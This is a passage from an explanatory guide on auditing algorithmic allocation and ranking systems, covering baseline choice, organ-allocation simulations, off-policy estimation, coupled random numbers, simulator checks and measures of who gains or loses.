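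Noisy data alone doesn't explain the lack of an effect from switching off, since that group was three times as large. The published p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for the effect on the index, which excludes the effect of about −0.12 expected if switching off had undone the shift.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and people who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. This also changed their chronological feeds, which consist of posts from followed accounts. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the chronological feeds they would have seen contained 9.0 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed chronological, an increase of 60 per cent. The 95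 per cent interval is wide (2.6 to 15.5 points) because only a few hundred participants supplied data on their feeds. No such difference existed before the experiment.

Suppose, for example, that 15 per cent of the posts in a user's chronological feed come from conservative accounts. After the user switches the algorithm on and follows some new accounts, that share is 27 per cent in the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent in the chronological feed. An auditor who compares the two feeds at that point finds a difference of 3 points, although the share of conservative posts the user sees has risen by 12 points. The comparison misses the other 9 points because they are in both feeds.

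The experiment does not prove that followed accounts fully explain the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news than those who had kept the default. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the difference, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey missed. Gauthier and colleagues say that the followed accounts help to explain the difference, while a press summary, the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), says that they explain it. The results also come from one platform in the summer of 2023, and X may have changed its algorithm many times since.

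Even so, the experiment is a good reason to distrust audits that switch a system off for existing users and find no effect. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election did this and found no detectable change in political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the algorithm could still have had an effect earlier, because its influence may last after someone turns it off. Other experiments take people off a platform entirely, so their baseline is no system at all. In one of these, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. But leaving a platform also removes the accounts people follow, so these experiments measure the effect of the whole platform rather than of its ranking alone.

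A platform can avoid much of the contamination by randomly assigning new users to the chronological or algorithmic feed before they have seen either one. It can also save each user's list of followed accounts before switching the algorithm on, and later build the chronological feed from that list. An outside auditor usually arrives too late to do either, and may have to rely on users who say they have always avoided the algorithm. Many of those users may have had the algorithmic feed by default at some point, in which case the comparison will probably understate the algorithm's effect.

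Other baselines can also be influenced by the kind of system being tested. People who have made decisions alongside a scoring program may have learned to agree with it. A language model that hasn't had preference training may still have learned from web pages containing chat models' answers. And if people stopped applying because a system kept rejecting them, a lottery among current applicants leaves them out.

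For feeds, European law now provides a baseline that platforms have to build and keep running. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. This version need not be chronological. A platform might show the posts that are most popular in the user's country, and a small publisher could do worse under the profiled feed than under a chronological one but better than under the feed of popular posts. The auditor also has to assign people to the profiled and unprofiled versions at random. On X, 63 per cent of those who had chosen the chronological feed had a college education, compared with 56 per cent of the others, so comparing the two sets of users would partly measure differences between the people.

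### When the auditor's version of the baseline is wrong

An auditor who wants to know whether a system is fair may use a simulated fair system as the baseline, even though nobody has ever run such a system. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the simulation is wrong.

The audit covers decisions such as lending, where location can reveal race or class. It pairs people with similar qualifications who live in different areas. A pair adds to the unfairness score if the person from the area with more members of a protected group gets the worse outcome. Some pairs will turn out this way by chance, so even a fair system scores above zero. The auditor has to simulate a fair system to find out how high it would score.

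Jafta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in the baseline. *Estimation error* arises when the auditor has to infer a quantity from limited data, such as the share of a neighbourhood that belongs to the protected group. *Specification error* arises when the auditor's model of a fair system could not match a real one, no matter what data the auditor had. More data usually reduces estimation error, but it can't fix specification error.

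To measure both, the researchers simulated cities of 800 people, so that they knew which cities had a fair system. In some of the fair cities, bad outcomes clustered in certain areas for innocent reasons, such as a weak local job market. When the auditor's model of fairness allowed outcomes to depend only on qualifications, the audit wrongly flagged 15.9 per cent of these cities. With the true model, it flagged 5.3 per cent, close to the 5 per cent that the test is designed to allow. In further simulations, the error rate of the model based only on qualifications rose from 11.0 per cent in fair cities with 400 residents to 21.4 per cent in those with 1,600, because the larger samples made it easier to detect that the model was false.

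An auditor who allows for more local variation will wrongly flag fewer fair cities but also detect fewer unfair ones. When the model of fairness allowed only broad regional differences, the audit detected 55.0 per cent of the unfair cities and wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of the fair ones. When the model allowed very fine local differences, the audit detected 11.0 per cent of the unfair cities and wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the fair ones. Detection falls because a model that treats almost any local pattern as legitimate will also treat discrimination that follows neighbourhood lines as legitimate. Jafta and colleagues conclude that the data cannot show how much local variation is legitimate, so a regulator has to decide this before seeing the outcomes.

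Borrowing a baseline from elsewhere causes a related error. The researchers set a threshold that 5 per cent of fair cities without clustering would exceed, then applied it to fair cities with clustering. It flagged 21.0 per cent of them. Two cities, which they picked to illustrate the problem, show how this can lead to the wrong verdict in either direction:

| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
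| Unfairness score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| Threshold calculated for that city | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |

With the borrowed threshold, the audit flags the fair city as unfair and passes the unfair one, while with each city's own threshold it classifies both correctly. Even then, a city that passes could easily be unfair, especially if the audit relies on estimates. With thresholds calculated city by city, the audit detected 43.8 per cent of unfair cities when it had the true qualifications and neighbourhood make-up, but only 22.4 per cent when it had to estimate them.

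These cities are all artificial, so the percentages will not carry over to a real lender or hospital, but the distinction applies even when the baseline was once a real rule. Suppose the auditor of the 100 places rebuilds the old rule from its documents but misses a clause that excluded some applicants from B. The rebuilt rule gives A 66 places and B 34, and the auditor reports that B gained six places from the learned weights when it really gained ten. Simulating a million applicants would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. The weights that researchers recovered from the old US lung rules have an error of this kind, because they smooth over the zone boundaries.

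### Rules for choosing and reporting

1. Start from the decision that the audit will inform. An organisation that may withdraw its learned weights needs to compare them with the rule it would go back to. If it is asking whether to rank people at all, it needs a lottery.

2. Describe the baseline in enough detail for someone else to run it, including the version, the dates, the scale of each input, any exclusions and the way it breaks ties. For human deciders, say who they were and what information they had.

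3. Check the rebuilt baseline against past decisions, as with written weights. If the two differ, correct the baseline or publish the error rate beside the findings. An error rate of 4 per cent matters little if the learned weights change 40 per cent of decisions, but a great deal if they change 5 per cent.

4. Find out what the system has already altered, and use data from before it did so. If no such data exist, treat a finding of "no difference" as weak evidence.

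5. Record the choice before looking at the outcomes. Jafta and colleagues suggest a time-stamped audit plan, for the same reason that medical researchers register trials in advance: it stops anyone from picking the baseline that gives the answer they want. They also recommend publishing the verdict under slightly stricter and slightly looser versions of the baseline.

6. Report at least two baselines: the rule in force before the change, and one that does not inherit that rule's distribution, such as a lottery. Publish the results for every baseline the auditor ran. If a group gains against one and loses against another, put both in the same sentence: "B gets ten more places than under the old rule and ten fewer than in a lottery." If a group loses against all of them, nobody can dismiss its complaint as a product of the baseline.

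## Building the simulation

The auditor can now apply both rules to the recorded applicants to see who would have got a place under each. This doesn't show whether Ben would have got one a few months later, or how much worse off he would have been without it. There are four main ways to estimate these outcomes.

| Design | What the auditor needs | What it can show | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
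| Replay | Recorded cases and working code for both rules | Who moves up or down in each decision | It ignores the effect of each decision on later ones |
| Discrete-event simulation | Records of arrivals and departures, and models of how people fare and behave | Who gets served over time, and what follows | The models may be wrong, especially for small groups |
| Off-policy estimate | Past decisions, their outcomes and the probability of each decision | Average outcomes under a new rule | It has no evidence on people the old rule never served |
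| Live randomised comparison | Time, and permission to use both rules on real people | Average outcomes that really happened | It is slow, may harm people, and cannot identify the individuals who lost |

### Replaying recorded cases

When a kidney becomes available in the US, the matching system screens out the patients who cannot use it and ranks the rest in a list called a match run. In *Match-Run Analysis for Designing and Evaluating Allocation Policies*, Wood, Lyden and colleagues re-sorted the real match runs for donors from January to June 2024 under each of four proposed policies. They grouped patients by cPRA, the percentage of donors whose kidneys a patient's antibodies would attack.

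| cPRA | Median place under current policy | Median place under the four proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 4,525 | 4,245 to 4,249 |
| 98% | 735 | 287 to 349 |
| 99% | 664 | 186 to 221 |
| 100% | 2 | 52 to 62 |

The patients who were hardest to match fell from second place to somewhere between 52nd and 62nd, while those at 98 and 99 per cent moved up several hundred places. An average over all hard-to-match patients could easily have hidden this drop. The national kidney committee had wanted to avoid such a drop, saying in July 2023 that access for the most sensitised patients should not fall below its level under current policy.

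A replay needs no model of anyone's behaviour, which makes it quick and hard to dispute. But it shows only how patients would be ranked, not who would receive a transplant, and it doesn't carry the result of one allocation into the next. If the learned weights rank Ana first on Monday and again on Tuesday, a replay assigns her both kidneys, although she would have left the list after the first. The patient ranked second on Tuesday then seems to miss out, but would in practice have received that kidney. Wood and colleagues recommend replay as an early check for problems, before a full simulation.

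### Simulating the queue

A discrete-event simulation removes Ana from the list on Monday. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, built one called MoLAPS from the records of 10,279 adult patients and 8,289 donors between 2017 and 2019. Simulated patients join the waiting list on the dates the real ones did. Whenever a donor arrives, the program goes through these steps:

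1. It updates each waiting patient's age, test results and medical score.
2. It removes patients who cannot use the lungs and ranks the rest under the allocation rules.
3. It takes the first patient, calculates the probability that the patient and hospital would accept the offer, and draws a random number to decide whether they do.
4. It moves down the list until someone accepts or the number of offers reaches a limit, in which case the lung goes unused.
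5. It takes the recipient off the list and moves on to the next event.

Because each decision changes who is waiting for the next one, a person who seems to have lost a place may only have to wait longer for it. Ben lost his place under the learned weights, but he can apply again. If his need rises from 0.5 to 0.7 over the following year and his waiting-time score reaches 1.0, he will score 0.76 under the learned weights, as high as Ana's winning score, and will probably get a place. The simulation would record that he waited a year longer.

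A year's delay may be fatal for a lung patient, so the program also needs a model of what happens to people who wait. This model is the most important part for an audit of displaced people and the hardest to check, because some patients who received lungs in reality do not receive them in the simulation, and no record exists of how long they would have lived without them. For each of these patients, MoLAPS searches for someone in the same age category who never had a transplant, had similar predicted survival and stayed on the list longer. It then copies when and why that person left the list (death, recovery or another reason). If the people who got transplants differed from their matches in ways the records do not capture, the copied outcomes will be wrong.

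Zilberstein and colleagues had the same problem with heart transplants, and used statistical survival models fitted to 60,055 transplant outcomes and 120,282 records of survival on the waiting list. The life years their policy gained from transplants that never took place are therefore predictions. They optimised the policy on data from January to March 2019 and tested it on the rest of the year, which is good practice. But the survival data run from 1987 to 2022, which includes the test months, so the survival models may have been fitted to outcomes from the test period.

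Simulations of this kind can show whom a reform would disadvantage. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* tested removing a programme for older patients. Waiting times became less unequal for younger adults and transplants lasted slightly longer on average, but older patients had worse access. An outside auditor may not need to write a simulator from scratch. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which runs simulations for US policymakers, offers its simulator, OASim, to researchers who sign a data use agreement. According to SRTR's *Simulation Analysis*, ready-made policy and model files are so far available only for kidneys.

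### Estimating outcomes from old decisions

Off-policy estimation works best when the old rule was partly random. Suppose a charity sent caseworkers to some of the people who asked for help, choosing them partly at random and recording the probabilities. It now wants to know how many people would do well under a new rule.

The simplest method is inverse-propensity scoring. It keeps the cases in which the old and new rules agree, and gives extra weight to those in which the old decision was unlikely:

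V = (1/n) Σ_i 1[π(x_i) = a_i] × r_i / p_i.

Here x_i describes person i, a_i is what the charity did, p_i is the probability of a_i under the old rule, and r_i is the outcome, which is 1 if the person did well and 0 if not. The new rule's decision is π(x_i), and the bracket equals 1 when that decision matches a_i and 0 otherwise. If the charity visited only one in five people of a certain kind under the old rule, each person it visited represents five.

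| Person | Old decision | Its probability | Outcome | New decision | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visit | 0.8 | 1 | Visit | 1.25 |
| 2 | Visit | 0.8 | 0 | Visit | 0 |
| 3 | No visit | 0.2 | 1 | Visit | 0 |
| 4 | Visit | 0.2 | 1 | Visit | 5 |
| 5 | No visit | 0.8 | 0 | Visit | 0 |
| 6 | No visit | 0.8 | 1 | No visit | 1.25 |

The contributions add up to 7.5, and dividing by six gives an estimated success rate of 125 per cent. This is impossible, but the arithmetic is correct. The estimates would average out to the right answer over many samples, but any one of them can be far off. Person 4's visit accounts for two-thirds of the total, and if that visit had failed, the estimate would have been 42 per cent.

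With thousands of people the overall estimate settles down, but the estimates for small groups may not. If the new rule would visit everyone in a group, the old rule visited each of them with probability p, and visits succeed at a rate μ, the standard error for a group of n people is

√[(μ/p − μ²) / n].

If the success rate is 0.5, the standard error is 0.02 for a group of 1,000 people who each had an 80 per cent chance of a visit under the old rule. For a group of 40 people who each had a 5 per cent chance, it is 0.49, so a 95 per cent interval would be wider than the range from 0 to 1. On average, only two of those 40 people would have had a visit, and there is a 13 per cent chance that none did. Auditors often most want to know about people like these, because a group that rarely got help under the old rule has the most to gain or lose from a new one.

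If the charity never visited a group under the old rule, no amount of data collected under that rule will show how well visits to the group would work. Every case in which the new rule calls for a visit contributes zero, because the charity never made one. The formula then returns a success rate of zero for that group when the rate is actually unknown, and an auditor who doesn't check for this could conclude that visits to the group would be wasted.

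Strict rankings create this problem for everybody. Under equal weights, Ben and Cy were certain to get places and Ana was certain not to, so each person's probability of getting a place was 1 or 0. The records show how Ben fared with a place, but not how he would have fared without one. An organisation can prevent this by allocating a few places near the cut-off by lottery and recording the odds.

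Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined this method with a model that predicts outcomes. If m(x, a) is the model's prediction for person x after decision a, their doubly robust estimate is

V = (1/n) Σ_i { m(x_i, π(x_i)) + 1[π(x_i) = a_i] × (r_i − m(x_i, a_i)) / p_i }.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's prediction for everyone, then corrects the model's errors using the cases where the old and new rules chose the same decision. Dudík and colleagues proved that it is accurate if either the outcome model or the estimate of the old rule's probabilities is good. In their tests, its estimates also varied less than those of earlier methods.

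Suppose the charity's model predicts a success rate of 0.6 with a visit and 0.4 without. Person 3 now contributes 0.6 instead of 0, and person 4 contributes 0.6 + (1 − 0.6)/0.2 = 2.6. The average over all six is 0.98, which is a possible success rate. But if person 4's visit had failed, the average would have been 0.15, so that one outcome still moves the estimate by 0.83, as much as before. For people the old rule never visited, the correction is always zero, so their estimate is only the model's prediction, based on how visits worked out for other kinds of people.

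### Running both rules on real people

A live comparison randomly assigns people to the two rules and observes the outcomes. The experiment with X's feeds and the staggered start of Mexico's PROGRESA payments were both live comparisons. Weaver and Pyke note in *Background and Methodology in Simulation Analysis* (2023), SRTR's guide to its methods, that organ allocation rules cannot be compared this way.

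Where possible, testing the rules on real users avoids having to model how people behave, but it requires many users. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in a group's success rate from 50 to 45 per cent, the auditor needs about 1,600 members of that group under each rule. If the group makes up 5 per cent of users, that means 64,000 users across both rules.

Comparing the two rules is also difficult when places are scarce. If a service scores half its applicants with the learned weights and half with the old ones, both halves compete for the same places, and the applicants whose rule gives higher scores will get more of them. Assigning whole offices or whole weeks to one rule avoids this but leaves fewer independent comparisons.

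Even a perfect trial reveals only averages, because each person experiences one rule and no one can see what the same person would have got under the other. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) point out in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* that a simulation can in principle show both outcomes, as long as its two worlds differ only in the rule. Many simulation programs don't meet that condition.

### Why two simulated worlds drift apart

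Programs usually get their random numbers from a generator that produces a fixed list from a starting value called a seed. Using one seed for both rules isn't enough to couple the two worlds. Both get the same list, but the program takes the next number each time it needs one, and one rule may need more numbers than the other.

Imagine that Ana, Ben and a fourth patient, Dee, are waiting for kidneys. Ana's hospital accepts 20 per cent of offers, and Ben's and Dee's accept 50 per cent. In the simulation, a hospital accepts an offer if the random number is below its acceptance rate. The list of random numbers begins 0.31, 0.12, 0.84. On Monday the baseline offers a kidney to Ben first, while the learned weights put Ana ahead of him. On Tuesday both rules offer the next kidney to Dee.

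| Offer | Baseline | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, to Ana | None | 0.31: declines |
| Monday, to Ben | 0.31: accepts | 0.12: accepts |
| Tuesday, to Dee | 0.12: accepts | 0.84: declines |

Both rules treat Dee identically, but she gets a kidney in one world and not in the other, so she looks as if she was displaced. Her result differs because the offer to Ana used up a random number, which changed the number drawn for everyone after her. In Buffalo and colleagues' example, a vaccine with no effect changes the course of a simulated epidemic because the program draws an extra random number to check whether each dose worked.

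Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "Dee, Tuesday's offer". Dee then gets the same number in both worlds, whatever happened on Monday. The auditor still has to decide which events count as the same. If Dee's next offer is a different kidney in each world, labeling the draw "Dee's third offer" gives her the same number in both, while labeling it with the particular kidney gives her different numbers. Using the first label assumes that the model already includes everything about the kidney that affects Dee's answer. Buffalo and colleagues argue that no program can make this choice automatically, so the auditor should state it in the report.

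Coupling matters far more to an audit of individuals than to a study of totals. Suppose two rules are identical and a patient has a 50 per cent chance of a transplant under each. If the runs are independent, the patient will get a transplant in the first run but not the second in a quarter of all pairs. An auditor counting those pairs would report a 25 per cent risk of displacement, while fully coupled runs would give the correct figure of zero.

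SRTR's older studies were only partly coupled. As Weaver and Pyke explain, every policy faced the same sets of randomised patient and donor arrivals, but the random draws that determined whether a patient accepted a given organ could differ between runs. This is adequate for comparing group averages over many runs, but it would not reliably identify which people lost a transplant.

### How many repetitions, and how fast

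For M pairs of runs with outcomes Y₀ under the baseline and Y₁ under the learned weights, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / M.

Suppose the number of places that go to group B varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 under either rule. The auditor wants to know the difference between the rules to within about one place, which requires a standard error of 0.5. With independent runs, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is 200, so the auditor needs 200/0.25 = 800 pairs. If coupling raises the correlation between the two worlds to 0.95, the variance falls to 10 and 40 pairs are enough.

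Coupling reduces the number of runs needed, but by less when the rules make the simulated worlds diverge further. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, measured the reduction in models of public health programmes. For a programme to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth, coupling cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 38 when the programme reached 10 per cent of women, but only by a factor of 3 when it reached 90 per cent. For a programme of male circumcision against HIV, the factor was 24 for infections averted after five years and 1.4 after fifty, by which time the programme had affected almost everyone in the model. Coupling should therefore help an auditor a great deal when comparing two similar sets of weights over a year or two, but much less when comparing a ranking with a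 lottery over decades.

Estimates for individuals need more runs than estimates for groups. If a patient loses a transplant in 10 of 100 coupled pairs, the estimated risk is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 1,000 pairs and the same estimated risk, the margin is about 2 percentage points.

Until recently, that many runs were impractical for US kidney policy. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, cut the time to simulate one year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They worked with the national kidney committee, presented results from 50,000 policy simulations, and gave members a website where they could explore the results and search for policies themselves. If each of those runs covered one year, running them one after another would have taken about 34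 years with the old program and would take about nine days with the new one. The team used the results to highlight four policies, each of which balances the committee's goals differently.

The new algorithm uses the same model as the old simulator, so it produces the same answers faster, with the same errors. Searching through thousands of policies also makes it likely that the top-scoring one owes part of its score to chance. If 50,000 policies were equally good and each estimate contained some random error, the best-looking one would appear more than four standard errors better than the average. Rerunning the finalists with new random numbers can reveal this kind of luck. A policy may also score well because of a flaw in the model, for instance if it sends organs to a group whose survival the model overestimates, and only a check against data that the model has not used can reveal that.

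Even when the simulation itself runs quickly, a single study at SRTR may take several weeks to several months, including the design, the checks and the report.

### What a static simulation leaves out

Most of these simulations change the rule and hold everything else fixed. Wood, Weaver and colleagues (2024) defend this approach in *Principles for simulating the organ allocation system*, arguing that nobody can reliably predict how transplantation will develop and that changing several things at once makes it hard to tell which one produced the result. This is sensible for a first comparison, but people respond to rules, and the effects of their responses can fall on particular groups.

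In transplantation, much of the response comes from hospitals, which may turn an organ down. *simKAP*, a simulation of kidney allocation, matched real data best in almost all scenarios when it included both these clinical decisions and a changing waiting list. But a model of acceptance fitted under the old policy may not hold under the new one. If a new rule offers hospitals more organs from far away, they may become more willing to travel, or more selective. Weaver and Pyke suggest running the simulation with hospitals that care a great deal about distance, then with hospitals that care little, and treating the historical pattern as the middle case.

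A new allocation rule can also change the supply of transplants. SRTR's 2023 simulation of kidney and pancreas policies did not model whether organs would go unused. If a new rule made offers harder to place, and the share of unused kidneys rose from 20 to 22 per cent, one transplant in forty would be lost. A simulation that places every organ would miss this, and would show all the transplants one group lost as gains for another group when some of them went to no one.

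Some effects build up over repeated decisions. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Lydia Liu and colleagues, models lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. An applicant with a 60 per cent chance of repaying would then lose 15 points on average by getting the loan. A lender that has to approve equal shares of two groups may approve many such applicants from the group with lower scores. That group then gets more loans, which a static audit would count as a gain, but its average score falls. *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, simulated lending and other decisions over many rounds. In the lending simulation, a lender gave creditworthy members of both groups the same chance of a loan within each round, but their chances differed over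 the whole simulation because the pool of applicants changed. Both models are deliberately simple, so they show that such reversals are possible but not how common they are.

Some researchers now use language models as stand-ins for people to model responses that nobody has recorded, with mixed results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, a 2024 paper, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, a 2025 project by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated twins averaged only about 0.2 across 19 studies. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's, and were more accurate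 for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

That last pattern is a serious defect for an audit of who loses out, because the simulated people would be least reliable for many of those the audit is meant to protect. The simulations may still suggest reactions the auditor had not thought of, which the auditor can then look for in real data.

### Checking the simulation

*Principles for simulating the organ allocation system* recommends testing a simulator again for each new question, because one that is good enough for one question can be useless for another. It cites a study in which the national liver simulator did not effectively predict decisions about offers for children. An audit should at least test its simulator on each question it is used to answer.

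1. **Reproduce what happened under the baseline, group by group.** MoLAPS matches the national total almost perfectly and some groups much less well:

| Lung recipients, 2017–2019 | Actual | Simulated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,352 | 7,345 | −0.1% |
| Black | 702 | 805 | +14.7% |
| Hispanic | 647 | 703 | +8.7% |
| White | 5,774 | 5,585 | −3.3% |
| Aged 65 to 74 | 2,439 | 2,204 | −9.6% |

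The close match on total transplants is weak evidence, because Shin and colleagues had tuned the program to reproduce the number of unused lungs, which nearly determines the number of transplants when the set of donors is fixed. The ethnic breakdown matches poorly, with a p-value below 0.0001 when the test is run on the actual patient counts. Shin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.94, which would mean excellent agreement, but the test gives that value for the percentages, as if there had been only 100 patients.

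Comparing a simulated new policy with real history would wrongly credit the policy with about 100 extra transplants for Black patients, because the simulator produces the same excess under the old policy. SRTR avoids this error by comparing simulated results only with a simulated baseline, and it often reports only whether a figure would go up or down. The excess then cancels out if it is about the same size under both policies, which the auditor has to assume.

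2. **Test the rules that must never be broken.** No patient receives an incompatible organ, nobody gets a transplant after dying, and the program never places more organs than donors supplied. Shin and colleagues followed individual patients through the simulation to look for such faults. For coupled runs there is another good test: run the baseline against a copy of itself that draws some extra random numbers and does nothing with them. If a single person's outcome changes, the coupling is broken.

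3. **Vary the assumptions.** The auditor should change each one that could plausibly affect who loses, such as how often hospitals accept offers or how quickly waiting patients get worse, and record which findings survive. It also helps to give every organ to the first patient on the list, which Weaver and Pyke suggest as a way to see whom the rule itself favours. The variations have to make sense together. Wood, Weaver and colleagues criticise a liver study that increased the number of donors without making them older, as real donors had become, or updating the waiting list. They regard its scenario as too far from reality to guide any decision.

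4. **Try the simulator on a different period.** Shin and colleagues ran theirs on data from 2016, when an earlier geographic policy was in force. It got the number of transplants roughly right (2,149, against 2,222 in reality), but it had 276 people dying on the waiting list when 163 did. Some of that gap arises because the program was applying the later rules to the earlier patients. An auditor who fits the simulator to one policy and then uses it to judge another should expect errors of this sort, and they may be larger than the effect in question.

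5. **Compare the forecast with what happened later.** Before the US changed its kidney policy in 2021, SRTR's simulations projected better access for children, women, ethnic minorities and patients who are hard to match. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, a review, describes an early follow-up at one large centre, which did see more offers and more transplants. There were also concerns about lower-quality organs and longer times in cold storage. One centre's totals cannot confirm a national forecast about four groups, and donors and patients change for reasons that have nothing to do with the policy. A fairer test is to wait a year, feed the simulator the patients and donors who really arrived, and see whether it predicts who got the organs. The organisation should save the program and its original predictions when it adopts the new weights, because a simulator that someone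 has since adjusted to fit the results can no longer fail the test.

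## Measuring who gains and who loses

A simulation gives each person i one outcome under the baseline, Y_i0, and another under the learned weights, Y_i1. The change is Δ_i = Y_i1 − Y_i0. The outcome can be whether the person gets a place (1 for yes, 0 for no), years of life, or the number of users who see the person's posts. The auditor has to reduce thousands of these pairs to a few numbers that still show who lost.

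Totals and averages don't show who gains and who loses, because gains and losses cancel. For example, two lung allocation policies could lead to the same number of deaths but among different patients.

Measuring only one outcome can also be misleading. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) compares feeds with a baseline on both the share of recommendations that creators receive and the share of users they reach. A creator whose posts appear more often, but to fewer people, gains on the first measure and loses on the second.

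### Why inequality indices don't help

The Pittsburgh study measured inequality with the Gini index. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024), a case study of Twitter, gives its formula for n people, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

G = Σ_p Σ_q |Y_p − Y_q| / (2n Σ_p Y_p).

Suppose a feed gives one account 80 views and another 20. The difference of 60 counts twice, once in each direction, so the Gini coefficient is G = 120/400 = 0.30. If the learned weights give the first account 20 views and the second 80, G is still 0.30, although the first account has lost three-quarters of its views.

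Economists designed the Gini index to ignore who holds which place in a distribution. *Extended Gini Index* (2020) explains that the anonymity axiom requires indifference between two distributions if one results from swapping two parties' well-being. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) calls this property symmetry, lists it among the core requirements for an inequality measure, and traces it to a 1920 work by Dalton. Anonymity is sensible for comparing two countries, because it doesn't matter which citizen is rich. But an audit compares two rules for the same people, so it matters who gains and who loses. The Twitter study chose the Gini index and the share of engagement going to the top 1 per cent because neither requires demographic data, but these measures can't show whose engagement fell.

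Other familiar measures have the same weakness. Suppose a service provides hours of home help each month:

| | Baseline | Learned weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Ben | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Cy | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Dee | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Eli | 50 | 10 | −40 |

Both columns of hours contain the same five numbers in a different order, so the total, average, median and Gini index are unchanged and don't show that Eli lost 40 hours.

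### Five measures

| Measure | Formula | Use | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change by group | (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} Δ_i | Finds groups that gain or lose on balance | Gains and losses inside the group cancel |
| Share displaced | (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} 1[Y_i0 = 1 and Y_i1 = 0] | Counts people who lose a place | Treats every lost place as equally bad |
| Change at quantile u | Q₁(u) − Q₀(u) | Finds whether low, middling or high outcomes move | Different people may hold the same rank |
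| Average for the worst-off fraction α | W_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q(t) dt | Measures how people at the bottom fare under each rule | The people at the bottom may change |
| Average change for the worst-affected fraction α | (1/α) ∫₀^α Q_Δ(t) dt | Measures the largest losses | Needs both outcomes for the same person |

Here n_g is the size of group g, and Q(t) is the outcome at quantile t, so Q(0.5) is the median. Q_Δ(t) is the quantile function for the changes Δ_i. The worst-off are the people with the lowest outcomes, and the worst-affected are those with the largest losses. For the five people above, the worst-off fifth averages 10 hours under both rules, while the worst-affected fifth, Eli, loses 40 hours.

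The share of a group displaced depends on whether the denominator is all applicants or only those who had places to lose. In the earlier example of 100 places, 18 of the 100 applicants in group A lost places, as did 6 of the 100 in group B, so by this count A's members were three times as likely to be displaced. But only 70 members of A and 30 of B had places to lose, and the rates among those people are 26 and 20 per cent. An auditor should publish both sets of rates.

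Changes across quantiles are easy to misread as changes for people. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, points out that comparing the lowest tenth of outcomes under two policies does not describe the effect on any actual tenth of the population. Economists who study incomes use a different curve for each kind of change, as *The Distributional Short-Term Impact of the COVID-19 Crisis on Wages* (2020) explains. An anonymous growth incidence curve compares the incomes at each rank before and after, regardless of who holds them. A non-anonymous curve follows the people who held each rank at the start. For the five people above, the anonymous curve is zero everywhere, while the non-anonymous curve shows a gain of 10 for the bottom fifth and a loss of 40 for the top fifth.

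According to the wage study, the non-anonymous version is more sensitive to measurement error. Random draws in a simulation cause a similar problem. Some people rank low in a baseline run only because they were unlucky. In a second, independent run their luck will usually be better, so they seem to gain even if the two rules are identical. Ranking people by their average outcome over many baseline runs largely removes this effect.

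### The worst-off fraction

*Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) develops methods for estimating W_α and for finding the policy that maximizes it. When α is 1, W_α is the ordinary average. As α approaches 0, W_α approaches the outcome of the worst-off person, whom the philosopher John Rawls thought a just society should put first. For the five people receiving home help, W₀.₄ is the average of the two lowest outcomes, which is 15 hours under either rule.

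Fan and colleagues applied the measure to a randomised trial of a US job training programme with 9,223 applicants. They looked for rules that use schooling and past earnings to decide who should be offered training, and estimated earnings 30 months later.

| Rule | Average for the lowest-earning quarter | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Offer training to nobody | $377 | $15,241 |
| Offer it to everybody | $451 | $16,520 |
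| Best rule found for the overall average | $453 | $16,673 |
| Best rule found for the lowest quarter | $531 | $15,773 |

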